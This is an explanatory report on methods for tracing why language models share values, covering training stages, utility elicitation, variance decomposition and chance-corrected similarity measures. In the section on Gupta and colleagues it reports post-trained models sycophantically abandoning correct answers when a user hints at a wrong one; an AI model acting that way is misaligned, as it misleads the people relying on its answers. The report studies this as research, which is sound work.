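# How to Test Whether Language Models Share Values Because of Pretraining, Post-Training or Distillation

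## How language models are trained and where shared values could enter

A large language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek are language models that their developers trained further to answer questions and carry out requests. Rival companies in the United States and China build these models and keep much of their training secret. Even so, the models often give similar answers when researchers ask which of two outcomes is better, or which of two countries should gain influence.

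There are three obvious explanations for why language models might share values. The models may have learned from overlapping text during pretraining. Their developers may have turned them into assistants by similar methods, with similar ideas of how an assistant should behave. Or the models may have learned from one another, since developers routinely train new models on text that older models wrote. A developer who wants a model with different values has to know the cause to decide whether to change the pretraining text, the assistant training or the older models whose text the new model learns from.

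### What counts as a value

"Values" here means stable patterns in what a model favours. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has inner experience.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Their list of outcomes includes a 10% fall in global poverty rates and the model receiving $500,000. The choice between these two, which this report calls the poverty question, is a value question that can be put to a model throughout its training.

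A single answer to the question is weak evidence of a value, because a model with no clear leaning often picks the same letter whatever it stands for. In close cases, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked each model every question ten times with the options in each order. A model that picks lower poverty in 19 of the 20 tries has a value in the sense used here, while one that picks A all 20 times counts as indifferent.

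A model's value profile is its set of answers to a fixed list of such questions, converted to numbers. The elicitation is the combination of prompts, answer format and scoring, and a different elicitation can produce a different profile from the same model.

### From raw text to assistant

Developers train a model in stages, and few publish the details. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which documented every stage of a family of open models in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and released the data.

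**Pretraining** comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model starts with random weights. At each position in a huge collection of text, it predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and computer code about 7%. Nobody tells the model at this stage how to answer the poverty question, but the mix contains many sentences that treat poverty as a misfortune, and presumably many by people who want more money.

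**Mid-training** continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more selective mix of data. Olmo 3's mix had 100 billion tokens, nearly 58 billion from sources the developers label synthetic. For example, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. About 6% of the mix was instruction data, meaning example requests paired with responses.

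These two stages produce a base model, which is trained to predict text and has had no post-training. Given the poverty question, it may produce an answer letter or another quiz item, since either is a plausible continuation. The Olmo case also shows that a base model's training data can include assistant text.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the base model to imitate example responses. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, was trained on about 2.3 million examples. QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, wrote many of the responses on mathematics and code, and DeepSeek R1 wrote those for chat and safety prompts. If some examples show an assistant saying it has no use for money, the model becomes more likely to pick lower poverty, even though no example contains the poverty question. Developers also select examples directly by the values they express. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, removed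 those whose reasoning reflected Chinese political values too strongly.

**Preference optimization** trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Human raters can judge which response is better, but for Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues relied instead on the assumption that a larger model reasons better. For each of 200,000 prompts, they used a response from Qwen 3 32B as the preferred one and a response from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B as the rejected one. Any consistent difference between the two models' responses, including in the values they express, can then affect the trained model.

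Olmo 3 Think then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training reinforces those that score well. A program can check the answer to a sum, but for open-ended chat a second language model gave each answer a score between 0 and 1.

Post-training consists of SFT and all later training, and the finished assistant is a post-trained model. A developer's recipe is the data, methods and settings it uses for post-training.

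### The finding that prompted the question

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's separate choices form one consistent ranking. They wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and collected forced choices between pairs of them from 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. The outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only some, repeatedly selecting pairs whose order was still uncertain or whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons.

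To turn choices into numbers they fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome a utility that varies around a mean μ with variance σ², and it predicts how often outcome x beats outcome y:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose lower poverty has a mean of 1, the $500,000 has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1, so the predicted share of choices for lower poverty is about 84%. To fit the model, researchers estimate the means and variances from the observed shares.

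Each model ends up with a list of 500 means, and that list is its value profile. To compare two models, u and v, Mazeika and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of their lists:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / ( √Σuᵢ² · √Σvᵢ² )

A value of 1 means the two lists are proportional, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other. The researchers then sorted the models by accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used to measure capability. Similarity between models rose substantially with accuracy, across different model families. The researchers called this pattern utility convergence.

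A second measure showed the same pattern. It was the standard deviation of each outcome's utility across a model and its four nearest neighbours in MMLU accuracy, averaged over outcomes. This spread fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.976. The correlation somewhat overstates the trend, because neighbouring points share most of their models, which smooths the curve.

Two other things could inflate the result. Nearly any model will rank a kayak above an asteroid strike, so a fair comparison needs a baseline for agreement on such obvious choices. The less capable models were also less consistent, and preference cycles (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1% only in the largest models. Inconsistent answers make a model's preference profile noisy, and noisy profiles correlate poorly with all others, so part of the rise may reflect better measurement of the larger models rather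 than a change in what they favour.

Mazeika and colleagues hypothesized that pretraining data caused the convergence, by analogy with evidence that large models come to represent facts about the world in similar ways. They did not test this hypothesis. The models they list for most of their experiments are all chat models, so the study does not show what values models had before post-training. They also did not vary the pretraining text while holding everything else fixed.

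One of their own experiments points to a rival explanation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small post-trained model from Meta, to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly on 10,196 preference questions. Agreement with the assembly's majority on unseen questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that a modest amount of fine-tuning can substantially change a model's value profile, whatever values it acquired in pretraining. It doesn't show where the original convergence came from, because the experiment trained directly on preference questions and ordinary post-training does not.

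Later work found similar agreement in other models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, by Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), applies a related method to newer systems, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. The models choose between two people, companies or countries, for example by saying whose growing influence they would welcome more. *The One-Word Census* (2026), a study of how much the answers of 105 models overlap, describes the dashboard as finding that models rank the world nearly identically. Sainath, in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, compared three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, also finished assistants, and found that all three consistently ranked marginalized demographic groups highest and dominant groups lowest.

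### Three candidate sources

**Overlapping pretraining text** is the source that Mazeika and colleagues had in mind. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) points out that language models that perfectly fitted the same distribution of text would all be the same model. Developers who draw on the same public web are fitting similar distributions, and larger models fit them more closely, so similarity should grow with scale. But the same study found that copies of a model trained from different random starting points do not draw steadily closer as training goes on. The argument also does not explain why a finished assistant picks the same option on the poverty question nearly every time. Writers disagree, and a base model that fits their text well should reproduce the disagreement, which might mean choosing one option 60% of the time and the other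 40%.

**Similar post-training** could close that gap. Separate companies want roughly the same product, a helpful and inoffensive assistant that makes no demands for itself. They can write similar guidelines, give raters similar instructions and draw on the same public prompt collections. An assistant trained to be modest about its own interests will turn down the $500,000 whatever its pretraining text contained, so models can come to share this choice without one developer copying another. Pretraining can also supply a slight leaning that post-training turns into a near-certain choice. *The One-Word Census* cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models could not give random answers even on request, which fits the idea that post-training narrows the range of answers.

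**Distillation** means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs or output probabilities. If several developers use the same teacher, or similar teachers, their students may inherit similar values. This can happen even when the training text isn't about values. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that teachers trained on opinion data passed their value preferences to students through MMLU questions. This result is related to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that never mentions it.

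Distillation has no fixed place in the training sequence. It is a route, and Olmo 3 shows how many entrances it has:

- In pretraining, the web pages run up to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and *The One-Word Census* notes that models increasingly write the web on which other models train. Chatbots also influenced the choice of pages. Ettinger and colleagues scored pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, and they repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times.
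- In mid-training, the mix contains text from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and several Qwen models.
- In SFT, the student imitates responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.
- In preference optimization, both the preferred and the rejected responses come from Qwen models.

The judge in reinforcement learning is a borderline case, since the student trains on another model's scores and not on its text.

Post-training and distillation can overlap, so asking which one produced a shared value is often the wrong question. Training Olmo on DeepSeek responses during SFT is both. Even the citizens' assembly experiment involves both, because Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the citizens and a smaller model was trained on its votes. It is more useful to distinguish developers who independently make similar choices from developers whose models inherit those choices from a shared teacher.

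### Why a table of similar models fits all three

If the values of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3 were compared, pretraining on overlapping web text would predict high cosine similarity between every pair. Similar post-training would predict the same result, as would a shared supply of model-written training data.

The rise with scale does not show which explanation is right. Larger models fit shared text more closely, but they may also learn the assistant role more consistently. In Mazeika and colleagues' sample, capability also depends partly on release date. Llama 2 13B, for example, scores below the smaller but later Llama 3.1 8B. Later models have had more opportunity to train on the output of earlier ones.

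Finding that models from one company resemble each other most would also reveal little about where their shared values come from. Two Llama models of the same generation probably share pretraining text, a training recipe and any teacher models, so all three explanations predict a strong resemblance. Comparing more models has the same problem, because models that share one source usually share the others. The explanations make different predictions only when one source changes and the others stay the same, as when two developers apply the same post-training data to base models trained on different text.

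## What it means to attribute similarity to a source

"Why do these models share values?" has no single answer because the alternative for comparison is unspecified. In *Why ask Why?*, Gelman and Imbens (2013) use the example that taller people earn more. One researcher may explain this by adult health and another by childhood nutrition, and both can be right. Gelman and Imbens advise using a "why" question to generate "what if" questions, each about the effect of a defined change.

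For two models, the three candidate sources give three "what if" questions:

- How similar would the models be if their pretraining text had not overlapped?
- How similar would they be if their developers had used unrelated post-training recipes?
- How similar would they be if neither had learned from another model's output?

A claim that similarity comes from a particular source must also specify what would replace that source. Suppose an investigator splits the public web at random into two halves and pretrains one model on each. The models share no documents, but both halves contain the same mix of opinions about poverty, so the models' values will probably be similar. Pretraining one model on English newspapers and the other on Chinese ones is a much larger change and could give a different result. Both experiments remove "overlap", so the investigator has to say which kind of overlap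 the claim is about.

### A model of one value score

Take a single value score, such as the percentage of tries in which a model picks lower poverty over the $500,000. The score of a post-trained model can be written as a sum:

y = μ + B + R + T + I + ε

- **μ, the shared component,** is the average score of all the models in the comparison.
- **B, the base-model effect,** is how far models built on a particular base model lie above or below μ on average.
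- **R, the recipe effect,** is the same quantity for a post-training recipe, leaving aside which model wrote its example responses.
- **T, the teacher effect,** is the same quantity for the model that wrote those responses. Model-written text that entered during pretraining counts towards B.
- **I, the interactions,** is whatever a particular combination adds beyond the separate effects, as when a recipe raises the score of one base model and lowers that of another.
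- **ε, the noise,** covers chance differences between training runs and between repeated measurements.

Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), writes the equation for a biological trait in the same way, with genes and environment in place of base model and recipe. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) fits a similar equation to language models' ratings of classrooms, with effects for the classroom, the rating item, the model and the prompt. It then divides the variance among these effects and the residual, but not the mean, because a constant has no variance.

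By convention, the base-model effects average to zero across the base models in the comparison, and the same is true for recipes and teachers. μ therefore includes anything that raises every model's score by the same amount, however large the amount.

### Explaining differences and explaining what is shared

Here are invented scores for the four models produced by applying each of two recipes to each of two base models. Both recipes use the same teacher, and a human sample scores 50.

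| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 60 | 64 |
| Base model B | 70 | 74 |

The four scores average 67. Models built on A average 62 and models built on B average 72, so the base-model effects are −5 and +5. The recipe effects are −2 and +2. Adding these effects to the overall average gives every score exactly (67 + 5 + 2 = 74, for example), with no interaction or noise. The highest and lowest scores differ by 14 points, 10 from the base model and 4 from the recipe. An investigator could correctly report that the base model explains 86% of the variance, since the base-model effects contribute 25 of the total variance of 29.

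None of this explains why all four models score above 50. The common shift averages 17 points, more than the whole spread, and quite different histories could have produced it:

- Both base models learned from the same web pages, which raised their scores by 17 points.
- Both recipes reward modesty about money, which raised the score of either base model by 17 points.
- The shared teacher passed on its own preference through the responses it wrote.

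If the recipes did it, post-training produced the entire shift even though the base model explains 86% of the variance.

Epidemiologists face the same problem. Rose pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) that comparing sick people with healthy ones cannot detect a cause that affects everyone equally. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, such comparisons would make lung cancer look like a genetic disease, because people would differ in susceptibility but not in smoking.

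The limit applies to some of the best-controlled work on language models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets, a design they call cross-tuning. They then tested whether the models' profiles of cognitive-bias scores cluster by base model or by dataset. Adding 0.2 to every model's score for one bias would leave the distances between profiles, and therefore the clusters, unchanged. Their finding that profiles cluster by base model is therefore about differences between models.

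Cosine similarity, which is used to measure utility convergence, depends on the shared component, but distance doesn't. Suppose two profiles each consist of the same vector of length 3 plus an individual deviation of length 1, with all three vectors at right angles. Their cosine similarity is 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9. Without the shared vector it would be 0, but the distance between the profiles would still be √2. To explain why all the models have high cosine similarity, an investigator has to explain the shared vector, and clustering by distance can't do that.

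Comparing language models with a human sample can show that there is a shift to explain. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most providers' models were far from a human baseline in their survey answers on moral concerns such as loyalty, fairness and sanctity. But people differ from language models in almost every respect, so the comparison does not isolate a cause. Models can also be far from the human baseline without all having moved in the same direction. In that survey, models clustered by provider, with most of OpenAI's apart from the others.

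To find the source of a shared component, an investigator has to remove the suspected common cause from some models or add it to models that lack it. In the invented example, the investigator could pretrain a third base model without the suspect web pages and apply both recipes to it. An average score near 50 would mean the shift depends on those pages, while a score near 67 would mean it can arise without them. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different text but judged it too costly.

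Testing only by removal can also mislead. If the web pages and the recipes would each be enough to raise the score to 67, removing just one leaves the score unchanged, and an investigator might wrongly dismiss both. Adding each source separately to a model that has neither would show that each can raise the score.

### Why the sources have no unique percentage shares

Attributing shared values 60% to pretraining, 30% to post-training and 10% to distillation, for example, only makes sense if the sources work independently. Lewontin illustrates the problem with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick can't show how much of the wall each man built.

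Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, use hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. For people who do both, not smoking would have cut the rate from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Not drinking would have cut it from 12 to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The shares add up to 142% because some cases need both causes.

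Value scores can behave the same way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores 50 with neither the web pages nor the recipe, 52 with only the pages, 53 with only the recipe and 67 with both. Removing the pages from the full combination eliminates 14 of the 17 points gained, or 82%, and removing the recipe eliminates 15, or 88%. To make the shares add up to 100%, one can average each source's effect over the possible orders of adding the sources, a method known as the Shapley value. This gives the pages 8 points and the recipe 9, but removing the pages would still lower the score by 14.

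Whether two sources seem to interact also depends on the scale. If each adds 1 to the scaled utility difference in the Thurstonian model, the first raises the probability of choosing lower poverty from 50% to 84%, and the second raises it only from 84% to 98%. Their effects are additive in utility, but when measured in percentages, each seems to weaken the other.

The share of variance attributed to each source also depends on which models are in the sample. Rothman and Greenland describe a strain of fowl that develops yellow shanks if it eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Similarly, a lab will attribute the variance to the base models if it applies one post-training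 recipe to ten of them, and to the recipes if it applies ten recipes to one base model.

When a base model and a recipe always occur together among released models, no statistical method can separate their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry describes a parallel case in which plants with genes for large size also tend to grow in richer soil.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of an interaction. It measured how often small base models preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite. Filtering for quality by keeping only the top-rated 10% of documents raised the score by 3.70 percentage points for one pretraining corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. Some of this may be chance, since scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points across ten training runs of a different, smaller model. Taken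 at face value, though, the results mean that whether quality filtering raises or lowers this score depends on the corpus.

Lewontin exempts additive effects from his criticism. If effects are additive, the gap between two base models is the same under every recipe, and an estimate from one set of models applies to another. Otherwise, he recommends recording the outcome of each combination of genes and environment, which biologists call a norm of reaction. Some philosophers defend causal readings of heritability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most think such measures have very limited use. Human geneticists can rarely record a norm of reaction because they can't raise the same person in several environments. Language model researchers can copy a base model and train each copy differently, so they can report the whole table of scores instead of percentage shares.

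### Present, revealed and caused

Suppose that a finished assistant nearly always picks lower poverty over the money. Three claims about its history are easy to confuse:

- **The value was present in the base model.** The base model already favoured lower poverty, either in its answers or in some internal trace that did not affect them.
- **Post-training revealed the value.** The base model had the leaning, and almost any assistant training would have brought it out, even training on nothing but arithmetic problems.
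- **Post-training caused the value.** The content of this recipe made the difference, and the same base model would not have ended up with the value under a different recipe.

Comparing a model before and after post-training often can't establish whether post-training revealed a value already in the base model or caused it, because the value would become visible either way. Applying other post-training recipes to the same base model can distinguish the two. Finding the value in the base model doesn't settle the question, since the original recipe might have produced the same value in a base model that lacked it.

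Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for these biases in models' behaviour and in their internal representations. They tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families, taking multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and adding a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that C is the answer. In four families, the base model switched to the wrong answer on at most about 4% as many questions as the post-trained model did.

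A base model could still register the cue without acting on it. Gupta and colleagues used a probe, a simple test applied to a model's internal activations, to distinguish questions on which the post-trained version gave in to the cue from those on which it did not. A probe scores 0.5 by chance and 1 if it is perfect. In the four base models, adding the cue improved the probe's score by only 0.01 to 0.09, while probes on the post-trained models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance. These figures use different baselines, so their ratio is only rough, but the base models contained at most a weak signal that post-training greatly strengthened. The comparison included only one post-training recipe per base model, so it is unknown whether any assistant training would have had the same effect.

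The fifth family, Qwen2.5, was an exception because its base model gave in more often than its post-trained version. Qwen's developers had used earlier Qwen assistants to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This may explain the result, though Gupta and colleagues could not test it. If it does, the base model's tendency to give in came from an earlier model's post-training.

Social stereotypes show a different pattern. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 1B's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, and that post-training barely changed the overall score. The base model already had the preference, so post-training did little to reveal or cause it.

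### Which design answers which question

| Question | Design that can answer it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do models agree more than obvious answers and noise would predict? | Compare them with human samples and with repeated measurements of the same model | Where the agreement comes from |
| Do related models resemble each other more than unrelated ones? | Compare released models with known lineages | Which of their shared sources matters |
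| Was the value present before post-training? | Use the same elicitation on a base model and its post-trained version | Whether post-training revealed or caused any change |
| When did the value appear? | Score successive checkpoints of an open model | Whether different data at that stage would have had the same effect |
| Would a different recipe produce a different value? | Change the post-training data and keep the base model fixed | Whether the effect holds for other base models |
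| Do differences follow the base model or the recipe, and do the two interact? | Cross-tune several base models on several datasets | Where the shared component comes from |
| Does the shared value depend on a particular kind of pretraining text? | Pretrain otherwise identical models with and without that text | Whether the result holds for much larger models |
| Can a student acquire the value from a teacher? | Train copies of one student on the outputs of teachers with different values | How much this contributed to the similarity of released models |

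## Checking that there is similarity to explain

Before tracing a shared value to its source, an investigator has to show that the models agree more than the test alone would cause them to. The result can change considerably with the questions the models answer, the way the investigator measures similarity, or the amount of similarity that counts as ordinary, so it is safest to decide all three before seeing any scores.

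### Choosing the questions

Easy questions can make different models look alike. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025) gave four quite different models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, a fixed set of value questions, and their scores were nearly identical. The same four models' scores differed clearly on newly generated questions designed to keep up with models as they improve.

The choice of questions can just as easily exaggerate the differences between models. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values, and focused on those on which twelve leading models disagreed. It found systematic differences between model families. But scenarios selected for disagreement can't show how similar the models are overall. To measure that, the investigator needs to select questions without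 regard to the models' answers, for example by randomly sampling questions that people really ask.

The test format matters too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and benevolence, in five American and five Chinese models. On a questionnaire, the models rated how well short descriptions of values fitted them. They also chose between courses of action in 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. The models resembled one another on both tests, but a model's questionnaire ratings correlated only 0.32, on average, with the values expressed in its choices. There were therefore two shared profiles to explain, and they may have different causes.

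### Agreement that chance would produce

Two models can agree often without having anything in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that each answer 90% of a test correctly and make independent errors. Both will be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the questions, so they agree on at least that many. For two models with 50% accuracy, the minimum is 25%.

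The usual correction divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. If we also count the 1% of questions that both models get wrong, the expected agreement in the example is 82%. If the models actually agreed on 91% of the questions, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. CAPA, a refinement by Goel and colleagues, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability a model assigns to each option instead of only its top choice.

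Correcting for chance can greatly reduce measured agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as graders of other models' work and found that, for every model, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement.

To calculate the expected agreement on questions like the one about poverty, the investigator needs to know how some reference group answers each question. The investigator can't use accuracy, because these questions have no right answer, or the frequency of each letter, because A and B swap meanings when the options change places. If 95% of people choose lower poverty, two people picked at random will agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Two models that agree on 90% of such questions are therefore no more alike than two people picked at random.

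The choice of reference group determines what the correction for chance removes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer. CAPA assumes that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options, but many models may choose the same plausible wrong option. Tieman and Markou therefore estimated chance agreement for each pair of their 38 models from how often the wrong answers of the other 36 matched on the same question. This is a good way to find unusually similar pairs. For shared values, however, it would count anything common to all 38 models as chance and so remove much of what the investigator wants to explain, a problem that a human reference group avoids.

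### Centring on the average

Correlation and cosine similarity also need a baseline. Here are invented utilities for four outcomes:

| Outcome | Average of many models | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global poverty falls by 10% | 9 | 12 | 6 |
| The model receives $500,000 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| The model receives a kayak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −15 | −15 | −15 |

A and B give opposite answers to the poverty question, but their profiles still correlate at 0.90, mostly because both put the asteroid far below everything else. Without the asteroid, the correlation is 0.32. The alternative to dropping obvious items is centring, or subtracting each item's average from every model's score on that item. That leaves A with +3, −3, 0 and 0, and B with −3, +3, 0 and 0, so their correlation becomes −1.

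Two people can have similar profiles simply because both are typical, a problem psychologists dealt with long before language models. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* distinguishes the normative part of a person's profile, which matches the average, from the distinctive part, which departs from it. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* subtracted the average for each item in a study of partners to remove the similarity that comes from being typical. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* explains why zero is the wrong baseline for uncentred profiles. Even randomly paired men have positively correlated job interests, so a father and son have to be more alike than random pairs for their similarity to be evidence of a family influence.

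Centring can greatly reduce correlations in language model data. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared lists of persona effects measured with different prompt templates. The lists correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 before centring and 0.15 to 0.63 after. The same arithmetic applies to value profiles, although the study did not measure them.

Subtracting the average of the models under comparison removes whatever they all share. With only two models, the centred profiles are always exact opposites, however similar the models' values are. With ten models that deviate from the average by equal amounts, the mean correlation between pairs is always −0.11. Centring on the models' own average can therefore show which models are especially alike, but not whether the whole group shares anything. To find out whether the group differs from people, the investigator should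 subtract the human average instead.

Some models also resemble all others more than average, perhaps because their answers are typical or contain little noise. Tieman and Markou separate this from the similarity of a particular pair by writing the similarity of models i and j as

xᵢⱼ = μ + gᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all pairs, g is a model's general tendency to resemble others, and e is what is special to the pair. Only a high e suggests that two models have a source in common that most of the others lack.

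### Comparing models with people

In Huang and colleagues' dilemmas, the value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or 1.00, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models', so most of what the models agreed on was a ranking that people share on average. The researchers subtracted 10 percentage points from every value's score to allow for random choice, but subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change a correlation.

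The human profiles were also much noisier. Each of the 47 participants answered about 107 dilemmas, enough to estimate how often they chose a value to within about 15 percentage points, while most models answered 15,000 questions in each of five wordings. When participants saw a dilemma a second time, they gave the same answer only 69.4% of the time. A fairer test would score each model on its own random sample of 107 questions. An investigator can also estimate the noise by measuring everyone twice. If a person's two profiles correlate at only 0.5, the profiles of two people with identical values should also correlate at about 0.5.

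*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used far more human data. It compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, using scores on the same ten Schwartz values. It measured the distance between groups using both their average answers and the spread around those averages. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the closest country. The difference in averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance.

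These results are compatible with the near-perfect correlation between models and people because correlation ignores how strongly someone holds a value. A model can rank values as people do while giving much more extreme scores, as Huang and colleagues saw in their data.

The models also differed from one another. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list GPT-4.1 as ranking stimulation first and Gemini 2.5 Pro as ranking universalism first. They also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the population of any country. This compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, so it is weak evidence of how much the models differ.

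### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Multiple-choice tests limit how much two models' answers can differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) instead gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses per model to each. Their main analysis covers 25 models. They converted each response to a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between responses to the same request.

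Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, reached 0.81, and their descriptions of an iPhone case shared whole phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or contamination with model-written text could be responsible, but they do not identify the cause.

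Whether a score of 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Random pairs of responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs answer different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a more demanding baseline from the responses of 43 of the original models. They looked for pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one response that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief.

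When responses to the same request were grouped by their embeddings, 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded the original study's similarity threshold of 0.8. When Claude Fable 5 labelled the idea in each response instead, 20% did. The median similarity of pairs with different ideas was 0.72 using embeddings and 0.70 using Claude's labels, compared with 0.11 for responses to different requests. Much of the apparent agreement therefore comes from answering the same request in a similar style.

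Some similarity remained. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs of responses by the same model had a similarity above 0.8, which is 1.9 or 3.1 times the share among pairs with different ideas. Because each pair came from a single model, this figure measures how much a model repeats itself, not how much different models agree.

Schaeffer and colleagues also gathered 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% of them compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The river is an ancient human metaphor for time, so the models may be reproducing what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

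Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took a human baseline from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They selected 390 prompts in 13 languages, most of which had at least three human answers, and gave them to 23 open-weight models. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were above the human level. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text outside English. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models' answers.

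This is the best evidence that models' open-ended answers are unusually similar, although the gap of 0.093 is much smaller than the gap in the original comparison with random pairs. Part of it could still be due to style, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues showed that length and the choice of embedding did not explain why one model's answers resemble each other, but they did not repeat those checks on answers from different models.

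Models can write similar text without sharing values. Two essays on opposite sides of the poverty question share a topic, much of their vocabulary and probably their layout, so their embeddings could be close. To compare values in open-ended answers, an investigator should first record which side each answer takes and then compare those positions.

### When refusals look like values

A single habit can also look like many values in a test. Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, found this while tracking how Olmo 3's values changed between training stages. They used a version of the test from *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* with 43,960 queries, each of which sets two of 265 values against each other. For each query, Claude 4 Opus had written 14 example responses, ranging from strongly opposing to strongly favouring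 each value. A judge model compares a new answer with these examples and scores it on both values. The value with the higher score wins, and the wins and losses across all queries produce a ranking.

For some values, such as intellectual property rights, the example that most favoured the value was consistently a refusal to help. Sun and colleagues gave each value a refusal score, the share of its most favourable examples that were refusals. These scores predicted the value rankings of many of the twelve models in the original study. The correlation was strongly positive for Claude models and strongly negative for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

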